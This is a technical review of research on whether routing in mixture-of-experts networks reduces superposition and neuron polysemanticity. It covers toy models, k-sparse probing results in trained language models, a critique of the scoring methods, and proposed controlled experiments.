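Training does not reliably find a good division of the features. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a network with two features and three one-dimensional experts three times, from different initial weights. In one run, the network sent every input to the same expert and had a loss of 0.08. In another, it sent a small share of inputs to a second expert and had a loss of 0.04. In the last, it used one expert for inputs with only the first feature, another for inputs with only the second, and the third for inputs with both, and had a loss of 0.025. How much superposition a trained MoE has may therefore depend on whether its router got stuck in a poor division of the features early in training.

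Chaudhari and colleagues connect routing with storage by defining when an expert occupies a feature. With $k = 1$, the router sends input $x$ to expert $i$ if $(w_i - w_j) \cdot x > 0$ for every other expert $j$, where $w_i$ contains the router's weights for expert $i$. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number doesn't change which expert receives it, so each expert receives a cone of inputs. An expert occupies a feature if the feature's direction lies in the expert's cone, which means the expert receives inputs in which only that feature is active. They call an expert specialized if it occupies some features and stores them with little interference from other features. With $k > 1$, an expert's region is a union of cones, and they caution that the definition may no longer work.

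They then set the router's initial weights by hand in networks with 20 features and four experts of five dimensions each. When each expert began with one feature, it stored only that feature monosemantically. In another run, the first expert began with the five most important features, the second with the next five, and so on. The first expert stored four of its five features monosemantically, but the others stored none of theirs that way. When the initial features were random, each expert stored only its most important feature or features monosemantically.

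These runs may be an easy test. Chaudhari and colleagues give the sparsity as 0.1, which by their definition means each feature is active on 90% of inputs. Dense networks also tend to avoid superposition when features are that common. However, Chaudhari and colleagues may have meant that each feature is active on 10% of inputs.

When all features were equally important, as in the main comparison, the experts stored all of them in superposition. The features that an expert initially occupied still had, on average, 1.03 standard deviations less interference than its other features. Initialization therefore affects which features an expert stores more cleanly.

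A larger experiment used 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with standard random initialization and another 100 with "k-hot" initialization, in which the router starts by assigning a set of features to each expert. They then counted how many features each expert stored monosemantically.

| Monosemantic features in an expert | Experts, standard initialization | Experts, k-hot initialization |
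|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Each expert has ten dimensions but averages about 0.7 monosemantic features with standard initialization and 1.0 with k-hot initialization. Nearly half of the experts with standard initialization have none. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that experts naturally organize around coherent features when initialized appropriately, but that conclusion describes only a small part of what the experts store.

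Routing follows these few features most closely when they are active alone. With k-hot initialization, an expert with one monosemantic feature received every input in which only that feature was active. It received only 24% of inputs in which the feature was active alongside others, compared with 10% of all inputs. The rest went to other experts, which had to either store the feature too or leave it out. With standard initialization, the expert received 67% of inputs in which the feature was active alone and 18% of those in which it was active alongside others.

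### An expert for every combination of features

Chaudhari and colleagues prove that if at most $a$ features are ever active together, and $a$ is no larger than the expert width $m$, an MoE could avoid superposition entirely by having a separate expert for each set of $a$ features. The router sends each input to an expert whose set includes all the active features, and that expert reconstructs the input exactly.

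Their proof assumes a router that looks up the set of active features, but an ordinary linear router can do the same job. It can score each expert by summing the input values of the features in that expert's set. No value is negative, so an expert that covers all the active features scores the sum of the whole input, and an expert that misses one scores less. If several experts tie for the highest score, they all cover the input, so the router can choose any of them.

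If $a = m$, the construction needs $\binom{n}{m}$ experts, or about 1.7 × 10¹³ for $n = 100$ and $m = 10$. The 100-feature network in the initialization experiment had only ten experts, each of this width.

Fewer experts are enough if each is wide compared with the number of active features, because one expert can then cover many sets of features. For example, 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and an expert of width 10 can cover 45 of them, so at least 110 experts are needed if no more than two features are active at a time. Those experts would have 1,100 dimensions in total, while a dense layer needs only 100 to store every feature without superposition. Similarly, the 190 experts needed for 20 features with two active at a time have 380 dimensions in total, while a dense layer needs only 20. The proof therefore supports an advantage for routing at equal active width, but not at equal total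 width.

The assumed limit on active features is also unrealistic for the toy data. If each of 20 independent features is active on 10% of inputs, more than two are active on about 32% of inputs. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the assumption holds only in the limit of extreme sparsity. They also overstate their result when they present the construction as an MoE that computes the same function as any given dense network. The construction reproduces its input perfectly, while a dense network in superposition generally makes errors when several features are active.

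### From reconstruction to computation

In all these networks, the hidden layer is linear and only has to preserve information. Like the residual stream, it has no privileged basis, so individual hidden units have no particular meaning in an expert with several dimensions. "Monosemantic" here means that a feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the others. The experiments don't measure whether neurons respond to one concept, except in networks with one-dimensional experts, such as the 20-expert network, where features in superposition must share the expert's only hidden unit.

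Elhage and colleagues built other dense toy networks in which neurons have meaning. In one, they added a ReLU to the hidden layer. Its neurons were monosemantic when features were common and became polysemantic as features got rarer. But a network that only reproduces its input does not need the hidden ReLU, and training tends to bypass it, for instance by setting biases that keep the neurons in their linear range. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Chaudhari and colleagues did not make a routed version of either network.

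Later toy models of computation also have no router, and they learn different kinds of solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks with one ReLU layer to compute the logical AND of pairs of features, and found dense circuits instead of the sparse weights that theoretical constructions generally rely on. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network that applies a ReLU to each feature learned sparse codes over its neurons, similar to those Hänni and colleagues had proposed. If such solutions depend on the task and the training loss, the effect of adding a router may too.

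Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large transformers, where the distribution of features is unknown. They mention that practical MoE models have richer routing, predict the next token instead of reconstructing their input, and learn from data in which features are not independent. They did not study performance on other tasks or how specialization develops at scale, and their methods don't extend naturally to large models. Herbst and colleagues cite the toy results as motivation for studying trained models, and they also leave open whether those results carry over.

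Experts do compute in a separate line of theory on why MoE layers learn well. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studies a classification problem whose inputs form clusters and which is hard for a single expert to learn. The paper proves that an MoE layer with nonlinear experts can learn it, because the router learns to recognize the cluster centres and gives each expert a simpler problem. Its experiments suggest that both the clusters and the nonlinearity are key to the success of MoE layers. The toy data of Chaudhari and colleagues have no clusters, so their results may understate what a router can do with more structured data.

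*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) extended this theory to predicting a continuous number. In their problem, each cluster has its own nonlinear function of one direction in the input. All clusters also share another function, but with positive or negative coefficients that add up to zero. The gradients from different clusters therefore conflict, and Kawata and colleagues prove that a single network fails to detect the clusters. In the MoE, some neurons in each expert first align partly with one cluster's direction. The resulting differences between experts let the router learn the cluster centres, and each expert can then learn the functions for its own cluster.

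The proof relies on an artificial training procedure that updates the experts and the router in separate phases and resets the experts in between. It also concerns conflict between gradients during learning, not interference between stored features. It assumes that the number of clusters stays fixed as the input dimension grows and that the relevant directions are nearly perpendicular, so there is no shortage of dimensions. Kawata and colleagues give a reason to expect experts to divide up a structured task, but their theorem would hold even if routing had no effect on superposition.

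## Are neurons inside experts less polysemantic in trained language models?

In most of the toy experts, individual hidden units had no particular meaning, so those experiments couldn't show whether routing makes neurons easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues studied this question in six MoE and six dense trained language models. They found that one neuron in the best expert usually predicts a concept more accurately than one neuron in the best layer of a comparable dense model. This is good evidence that experts concentrate information about common concepts in single neurons, but weaker evidence that those neurons are monosemantic, because the researchers did not check what else the neurons respond to.

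### How k-sparse probing works

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* introduced k-sparse probing in 2023. It searched for more than 100 features in seven dense models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed the method as a way to test how architectural changes affect polysemanticity. Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing to compare experts with dense feed-forward blocks. The procedure for one concept and one expert or block is as follows.

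1. Collect tokens that have the concept ($y = 1$) and tokens that don't ($y = 0$), and record the hidden activations $h$ on each.
2. For each neuron $j$, calculate how much its average activation differs between the two groups:

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 0]\,\big|$$

3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those neurons on three quarters of the tokens. It takes a weighted sum of the $k$ activations and converts it into a probability that the concept is present.
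5. Test the predictions on the remaining quarter.

With $k = 1$, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron's activation. Herbst and colleagues repeat the procedure with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons.

They score the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the concept, and recall is the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags. A perfect probe scores 1. If half the tokens have the concept, a probe that flags every token has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A probe that scores 0.7 on such data is therefore barely better than one that flags every token.

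Comparing probes that use one neuron with probes that use 64 helps show whether a concept is stored in superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes three neurons in one layer that all activate on the phrase "social security". Each also activates on many unrelated phrases, so none of them detects the phrase reliably. But those unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. A probe for a concept stored this way scores low with one neuron and high with several, while a probe for a concept with a dedicated neuron scores high with that neuron alone and improves little with more. Herbst and colleagues therefore take a high one-neuron score as a sign that the expert contains a monosemantic neuron for the concept.

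The ranking in step 2 ignores how much each neuron's activation varies. A neuron with large, erratic activations can outrank one with smaller but more reliable activations, so the one-neuron score may understate how well the best single neuron could do. This applies to both kinds of model.

### Twelve models and 58 concepts

The 58 concepts fall into four categories. Sixteen are parts of speech, taken from a tagged version of Wikipedia. Twelve are elements of LaTeX, such as superscripts and denominators, and 20 are elements of computer code, such as comments and function definitions. The remaining 10 are simple properties of the text, such as whether a token contains a digit or begins with a capital letter. Regular expressions, which match patterns of characters, locate the concepts in the last three categories.

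Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half with the concept and half without. They probed dense blocks on all of these tokens, but probed each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. With an even load, an expert would receive about 625 tokens in OLMoE and about 312 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This filtering can also leave unequal numbers of tokens with and without the concept.

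The study probed every layer, and every expert in each layer, and kept the best result for each concept. It therefore compares each model's best results, not its typical neurons. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, while its dense counterpart has 16 feed-forward blocks, so this selection and the filtering could both favour the MoE models.

The pairs have roughly the same number of active parameters.

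| MoE model | Experts per layer | Experts selected | Neurons per expert | Dense model | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 8,192 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 768 | Qwen3-4B | 9,728 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 4 | 1,536 | Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 66 | 6 | 1,536 | Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 2,880 | Ministral-3-3B | 9,216 |
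| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 14,336 | Pythia-12b | 20,480 |

The totals include shared experts, which run on every token: one for GLM and two for ERNIE. The twelfth model, OLMo-7B, is a larger dense comparison for OLMoE.

The two models come from the same family only in the OLMo and Qwen3 pairs. The two models in each of the other four pairs have different developers and training data, so they differ in much more than routing. Pythia-12b also lacks the gated activation function that the other models use.

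### What one neuron can predict

The MoE model has the higher average score in every pair, and the gap is largest when the probe uses one neuron. Herbst and colleagues plot the scores without tabulating them, so the values here are approximate. The averages lie between about 0.8 and 1 for all pairs and numbers of neurons, and the lowest belong to dense models. When the MoE models are grouped by routing sparsity, each group averages about 0.9 or more, even with one neuron.

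A gap of 0.1 in F1 can be large. On balanced data, if false positives and false negatives are equally common, F1 equals accuracy, so a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 would reduce the error rate from 15% to 5%.

The gap narrows as the probe uses more neurons. So the dense models contain much of the same information about these concepts, but a probe has to combine several neurons to read it. Part of the narrowing is unavoidable, since no score can exceed 1 and the MoE models start close to that limit. It is also unclear whether Herbst and colleagues choose the best layer and expert separately for each number of neurons. If they do, a concept's one-neuron and 64-neuron scores may come from different experts, and the difference between them doesn't measure how widely any single expert spreads the concept.

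Scores for individual concepts range from about 0.6 to 1. In all four categories, nearly every concept scores higher in the MoE model than in its dense counterpart. Herbst and colleagues do not discuss the few exceptions. Scores also vary less between concepts in the MoE models, while the dense models do poorly on some concepts. The limit at 1 again accounts for some of this, because scores that are nearly all close to 1 cannot vary much.

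Mixtral, which has the fewest and widest experts, scores higher than Pythia-12b but noticeably lower than MoE models with sparser routing. OLMoE also scores higher than OLMo-7B, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that total parameter count doesn't explain the result.

Many neurons in the same layer may each predict the same concept well. For each concept and layer, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts that scored within 95% of the best one. The count reaches roughly 40 of the 64 experts in some layers of OLMoE, and most or all of the eight in Mixtral. If these counts come from one-neuron probes, many experts have their own neuron for the same concept. This duplication doesn't make any neuron polysemantic, but it means a concept can be concentrated within each expert and still be spread across the layer.

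### Localized does not mean exclusive

A one-neuron probe shows that a concept is localized, meaning that one neuron is enough to predict it. A monosemantic neuron must also stay inactive when the concept is absent, which the probe tests only on the negative examples in its dataset.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* shows that a neuron can look monosemantic by its probe score and still be polysemantic. The researchers used probes to detect 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors", with negative examples that contained only one of the two words. Many individual neurons separated the positive and negative examples almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven". These neurons are among the paper's main examples of polysemanticity.

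Herbst and colleagues' negative examples are probably more varied, which makes their test harder to pass by accident. A neuron with a common second trigger would activate on many tokens without the concept, and its precision would fall. But the test could miss a rare trigger. If the 2,500 negative tokens are a random sample, a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 tokens has only about a one in four chance of appearing among them, and each expert is probed on even fewer negative tokens.

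Balanced data also obscure how often a neuron activates for other reasons in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold on 96% of tokens with a concept and on 4% of tokens without it. On balanced data, its F1 is 0.96. If the concept occurs on 1% of tokens in ordinary text, then in every 100,000 tokens the neuron activates 960 times with the concept and 3,960 times without it, so about four fifths of its activations are on tokens without the concept.

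*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports a similar case, a neuron for the titles of research papers. It had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, so the neuron may well be monosemantic, though for a broader concept than the one the probe tested. High scores alone can't distinguish it from the compound-word neurons; that requires examining everything that activates the neuron.

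Routing could make neurons more exclusive, because a neuron cannot respond to tokens that its expert never receives. How much this helps depends on how varied the expert's tokens are, which the probe scores don't measure either.

The sample of neurons is also small. The study uses only the best-scoring neuron for each concept, so its scores cover at most 58 neurons in each model, while OLMoE has more than a million in its experts. The conclusion that expert neurons are "consistently less polysemantic" extends the result to all the others, which may be quite different. The concepts are mostly common ones, and toy models suggest that important, frequent features are the most likely to get a dedicated neuron even in a dense network. The study includes few rare features, which are more likely to share neurons.

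A low one-neuron score is ambiguous too. A model might represent living female soccer players with three monosemantic neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". One neuron would then predict the concept badly and three would predict it well, as in superposition. Larger models may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that a large model could have separate neurons for all-caps abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, but no general neuron for all-caps text. Herbst and colleagues included all-caps words among the concepts they tested. A dense model with those three separate neurons would get a low one-neuron score on this concept. An expert that receives mostly code could get a high score with the same neuron for constants, because it would encounter few other all-caps words.

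The scores also can't establish how much superposition there is. Demonstrating superposition would require finding more features than neurons, but even the narrowest experts in the study have 768 neurons, enough for each of the 58 concepts to have its own. Herbst and colleagues infer less superposition from concepts being less spread out, which is plausible but indirect. They don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they expect some superposition to remain.

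*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* ran stronger tests on neurons that seemed to detect a language or a type of document. It recorded each neuron's activation on every token, then fixed the neuron at zero to see which predictions became worse. In the smallest model, disabling the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. But the neuron also activated on French names in English text, and the paper concludes that proving a neuron monosemantic is extremely difficult.

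### Do other studies agree?

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) made the closest independent comparison in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They trained small dense and MoE transformers, all with the same number of active parameters, on the text of chess games, where the board position provides known facts that a model might represent. Their coverage score, which is much like a one-neuron probe, takes the F1 of the single neuron that best predicts each fact and averages over all the facts. A second score measures how well the neurons together can reconstruct the board.

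| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU activation | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, gated GELU activation | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Standard MoE, 2 of 8 experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, version HD | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, version VD | 0.283 | 0.482 |

The standard MoE beat the dense model on both scores, which agrees with Herbst and colleagues. The agreement is valuable because Yang and colleagues scored neurons on all tokens, including those routed to other experts. They could do this because they multiplied each neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight, which makes the value zero whenever the expert isn't selected. However, the MoE had four times as many neurons in total to choose from.

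PEER and Monet, two designs with many small experts, scored below the dense model, so splitting a layer into experts doesn't always make its neurons more interpretable. Yang and colleagues suspect these two designs scored lower because they choose experts in a way that makes the experts' routing scores depend on one another. The activation function also mattered more than routing. Gating lowered the dense model's coverage by 0.10, while switching to the standard MoE raised it by 0.07. If gating also lowers coverage in language models, it can't explain why Mixtral scored higher than Pythia-12b, because Mixtral is gated and Pythia-12b isn't.

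The chess scores are also much lower than those of Herbst and colleagues. Even in the standard MoE, the best neuron for each fact about the board had an average F1 of only 0.42. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but experts evidently don't have a clean neuron for every concept. Yang and colleagues note that activations within a standard expert are still dense and can be polysemantic. Their modified design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in its experts and a router that favours experts with few active neurons. Switching to ReLU reduced the average number of nonzero neurons per token from about 4,091 to 166.

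Yang and colleagues also tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in language models, which avoids looking only at the best ones. A separate language model described each neuron, then used its description to predict which texts would activate the neuron. These predictions were about as accurate for the small version of MoE-X as for an SAE trained on a dense model. Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from this test about whether a standard MoE does better than a plain dense model.

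Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about exclusivity in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, although only for MoE models. They studied six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.7-Flash and a version of OLMoE. For each of nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output and kept the top 6.25% in every layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

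Neurons in experts therefore do specialize, but most of the important ones are important for more than one kind of text. Only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it, compared with about 60% if the nine groups' sets had been chosen independently at random. The comparison with chance is somewhat unfair, because four of the five subjects appear twice, once as free text and once as multiple-choice questions, and the two versions share many neurons. A neuron shared between subjects may also be monosemantic, since one that responds only to commas would be useful in all of them. Zhou and colleagues do show that a model can have one-neuron scores near 1 even when subjects share many of its neurons.

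In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer dense model and an MoE with equal active parameters on code, scientific papers and stories. To compare them, they trained a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of both models from one set of latents. Both models shared 18,940 latents, while 3,226 belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 mainly to the MoE. They conclude that the MoE has fewer but more specialized features.

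That conclusion goes beyond the measurements. Latents specific to the MoE were active more often than the shared ones, while those specific to the dense model were active less often. If the MoE's features were narrower, one would expect the opposite. Some supposedly shared latents pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati leave it to future work to check whether the latents are meaningful. They analysed a layer's outputs, not its neurons, so their results neither support nor contradict the probing study.

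In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate small SAE for each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Together, the SAEs explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 38.7% when the researchers randomly reassigned the SAEs to experts for each text. Knowing which expert ran is useful for decomposing its output. Part of the advantage is geometric, since an expert with 704 neurons can write to at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the SAEs' latents are interpretable.

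Bistras and Johnson propose, but have not yet run, a comparison that bears directly on Herbst and colleagues' claim. They would replace each SAE with the four neurons that contribute most to the expert's output on a given token. If those neurons reconstructed the output as well as the SAE's four latents, an expert's own neurons would be reasonable units for describing what it computes, though each neuron would still need to be checked for other inputs that activate it.

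## Is the difference due to routing or to extra parameters?

An MoE model has several times as many neurons in total as a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so it could have separate neurons for more concepts even if routing had no other effect. Herbst and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing OLMoE with a dense model of about the same total size, and OLMoE still scored higher. But that dense model has only a third as many neurons, and the scoring method favours MoE models in three ways. Experiments on other models suggest that extra width and sparse activation can each make neurons less polysemantic without a router. It is still unknown how much routing itself adds.

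### A dense model of the same total size

The dense model in this comparison was OLMo-7B. If the total number of parameters determined how clean the neurons are, OLMo-7B should score about the same as OLMoE, but OLMoE scored clearly higher. Herbst and colleagues call this strong evidence that sparse routing, "rather than raw capacity", is the main cause of the reduced polysemanticity. In their closing section, they more cautiously describe lower polysemanticity as "closely associated" with sparse routing.

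The result counts against the simplest version of the parameter explanation, but models with the same number of parameters can have very different numbers of neurons.

| | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Feed-forward neurons per layer | 8,192 | 11,008 | 65,536 |
| Neurons per residual dimension | 4 | 2.7 | 32 |
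| Feed-forward neurons in total | 131,072 | 352,256 | 1,048,576 |
| Blocks or experts to probe | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |

In these models, a neuron has three weights for each dimension of the residual stream. That makes 6,144 parameters per neuron in OLMoE and 12,288 in OLMo-7B, whose residual stream is twice as wide. OLMoE has about 6.4 billion parameters in its experts, while OLMo-7B has about 4.3 billion in its feed-forward blocks and far more attention parameters than OLMoE. OLMoE therefore has three times as many neurons overall and six times as many per layer.

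A network's shape may matter more than its size. In dense models trained on chess games, Yang and colleagues found that widening the hidden layer raised their coverage score more efficiently than widening the residual stream. OLMo-7B has fewer neurons per residual dimension than even OLMo-1B, because most of its extra parameters went into a wider residual stream and more layers. It is therefore a weak test of whether extra neurons would help a dense model.

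Muennighoff and colleagues also trained OLMoE on more data, about 5 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as the OLMo-7B releases received. This could favour OLMoE, since Yang and colleagues found that coverage kept rising after the loss had levelled off. But each OLMoE expert processes only one token in eight on average, or about 640 billion, so its neurons were trained on fewer tokens than those of OLMo-7B. Yang and colleagues argue that undertrained experts make direct comparisons with dense models unfair.

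Muennighoff and colleagues also assembled a new data mixture for OLMoE, with web text, code, mathematics and encyclopedic text. Code and LaTeX account for 32 of the 58 concepts that Herbst and colleagues probed, so the amount of either in the training data could affect the scores. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, though none of them shows that the conclusion about routing is wrong.

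### More candidates for the best score

Taking each concept's best result from any layer or expert keeps a poor choice of layer from disadvantaging either kind of model. But it also means that OLMoE's best result is picked from many more candidates.

The one-neuron probe tests only one neuron from each block in OLMo-7B and one from each expert in OLMoE. The best score for a concept is therefore the highest among 32 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons, compared with 1,024 of OLMoE's. If the probe picks an erratic neuron in a block, it never tests the better ones there. The same can happen in an expert, but the probe has 32 times as many chances to pick a better neuron in OLMoE.

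Having more candidates also gives more chances for one to score well by luck. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best expert, so they appear to have chosen it using the test scores they report. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose every candidate probe is right on 85% of tokens in the long run. A dense block has 1,250 test tokens for each concept, and the best of 32 such probes would score about 87%. If tokens are spread evenly across experts, an expert in OLMoE has about 156 test tokens for each concept, and the best of 1,024 probes would score about 93%. Luck alone would then produce a gap of about six points.

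The real effect is probably smaller for most concepts, because many experts score too far below the best one to beat it by chance. It could be larger when an expert receives few tokens. If an expert receives 20 of the 5,000 tokens, five are used for testing, and a probe with a long-run accuracy of 85% classifies all five correctly 44% of the time. Herbst and colleagues mention no minimum number of tokens in the paper or its appendices, although their published code may apply one.

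The paper does correct for small samples elsewhere. When measuring how specialized each expert's tokens are, it simulates an expert that receives the same number of random tokens, then subtracts that score from the real expert's score. A similar baseline for the probes would show how much of the gap comes from choosing the best of many noisy results.

### Tokens that the router has already sorted

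Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that they probe each expert only on the tokens it received, so the router has already acted as a coarse filter. Filtering is reasonable for their aim of measuring how an expert represents a concept on the inputs it processes. It is less suitable for comparing the expert with a dense block, whose inputs no router has filtered.

Suppose an expert receives 500 of the 2,500 tokens with a concept and 125 of the 2,500 without it. One of its neurons activates on 95% of the 500 and 5% of the 125. On these routed tokens, the neuron has an F1 of 0.97. On all 5,000 tokens, with its activation set to zero whenever the expert doesn't run, it misses 2,025 of the 2,500 tokens with the concept, and its F1 falls to 0.32. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how well the neuron detects the concept within the expert and the second how well it does so in the model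 as a whole. The two scores are the same for a dense neuron, because it runs on every token.

Which score is more useful depends on whether an interpreter can see that the expert ran. If so, they can use that fact along with the neuron's activation. But the two together contain more information than the activation alone, because the router used the whole residual vector to choose the expert. Some of the neuron's apparent monosemanticity may therefore come from the router.

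### Classes that are no longer balanced

Filtering can also change the share of tokens that have the concept. Suppose this share is $q$. A probe that always answers yes then scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

This is 0.67 when the classes are balanced, 0.89 when 80% of the tokens have the concept, and 0.95 when 90% do. In the example above, 500 of the expert's 625 tokens (80%) have the concept, so a probe on a useless neuron could score 0.89 there. A dense block would need a fairly good neuron to score as high on balanced tokens.

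Using the best expert's score makes the problem worse, because only one of the 1,024 experts has to receive far more tokens with the concept than without it for the score to be high. This seems likely for concepts such as punctuation, digits and mathematical notation, because routers often send similar tokens to the same experts. This imbalance would also make a concept look concentrated in one neuron, because a probe that always predicts that the concept is present scores the same with one neuron as with 64.

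Herbst and colleagues balanced the classes before filtering, but they mention no rebalancing afterwards and no comparison with a classifier that always answers yes. They also do not report how the classes were distributed within the winning experts, so readers cannot tell from the published scores how often this happened.

A later study suggests that imbalance doesn't explain the whole gap. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, repeated the probing with 20 concepts that describe a user's preferences, such as a formal or casual style. They scored the probes with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it. A probe that always answers yes scores 0.5, whatever the share of positive tokens. Probes on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral still scored higher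 than probes on dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, including when the probes used only one neuron.

Islam and colleagues used about 50,000 tokens per class, at least ten times as many as Herbst and colleagues used for a whole concept. However, these tokens came from only about 100 responses, and tokens from the same response share a topic and a style, so they provide much less independent data than 50,000 unrelated tokens would. Islam and colleagues also probed each expert only on the tokens routed to it, and chose the best expert by its performance on the test set. They acknowledge that choosing the best of many components favours MoE models, but they describe selecting on the test set as a way to mitigate this bias, when it is one of the causes.

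Islam and colleagues also compared how cleanly the features added by personalization separated from the original model's activations. They separated more cleanly in OLMoE and Qwen3 than in their dense counterparts, but less cleanly in Mixtral than in Llama-2-13B. Islam and colleagues conclude that this comparison is informative only within a model family, and they note that they could not fully isolate the effect of architecture because the models' training data differed.

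Researchers could remove most of these advantages without training a new model. They could treat all the experts in a layer as one block, set each neuron to zero when its expert doesn't run, and choose the best neuron on tokens not used for the final score. They could also give OLMo-7B an artificial router, for example by sorting its residual vectors into 64 clusters, assigning each token to the eight nearest clusters, and probing the dense block separately on each cluster's tokens. If OLMo-7B then scored as well as OLMoE, the original gap would reflect the scoring method rather than cleaner neurons.

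### What a decisive experiment would need

Better scoring would not remove the differences in training and width. To separate their effects from those of routing, researchers would need to train several models from scratch on the same data in the same order, with the same number of layers and the same residual width. The table uses OLMoE's layer dimensions as an example, though smaller models would be more practical.

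| Model | Neurons per layer | Neurons used on each token | How neurons are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE with a learned router | 65,536 | 8,192 | Router picks 8 of 64 experts |
| Dense, equal active parameters | 8,192 | 8,192 | All run |
| Dense, equal total parameters | 65,536 | 65,536 | All run |
| Wide dense with enforced sparsity | 65,536 | 8,192 | Layer keeps the largest activations |
| MoE with hash routing | 65,536 | 8,192 | Fixed rule based on the token |
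| MoE with random routing | 65,536 | 8,192 | New random choice each time |

If the dense model with equal total parameters had neurons as monosemantic as the learned MoE's, the extra neurons would be enough to explain the difference. If its neurons were less monosemantic, but those of the wide dense model with enforced sparsity matched the MoE's, the cause would be sparse activation, which doesn't require a router. Routing would have an effect of its own only if the learned MoE's neurons were more monosemantic than those of both dense models.

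The other two MoE models, which use hash routing and random routing, would help explain such an effect. Hash routing always sends the same token to the same experts, so each expert can specialize even though the routing isn't learned. With random routing, every expert must be able to process every token, so the experts have little opportunity to divide up the features, and much of the extra capacity would probably go into duplicates. If hash routing worked as well as learned routing, a consistent division of the tokens would be enough to produce the effect.

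A comparison also has to count only the neurons that the model uses. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained a standard MoE in which 32% of the experts were effectively unused. Changes to the training procedure reduced this to between 0% and 6% in later models. When they trained two kinds of router with the same procedure, the experts had similar specialization scores, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than the routing function. A researcher who compares models with different training procedures could easily confuse the effects of training and routing.

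The models must also be large enough, or trained for long enough, for the experts to learn. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models, varying the number and size of the experts while keeping the active feed-forward parameters fixed. MoE models with 10 or 20 million active parameters consistently failed to outperform dense ones, but those with 50 million or more often outperformed them. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data and compute as well as model size.

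Li and colleagues divided a dense block into two, four or eight smaller networks and ran all of them on every token, which left the total and active parameter counts essentially unchanged. Prediction became worse as the number of networks increased, so dividing a layer into modules was not enough to produce the usual benefits of an MoE. They conclude that these benefits come mainly from additional total parameters. Their study measured prediction, not interpretability, but it is a good template. Probing the neurons in the same models would show whether additional parameters also explain most of any difference in interpretability.

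### Which parts have researchers tested?

Yang and colleagues come closest to the full experiment with their chess models. They scored neurons on all tokens, which avoids the problems with filtering and class balance. The standard MoE still had higher coverage than the dense model (0.424 versus 0.356).

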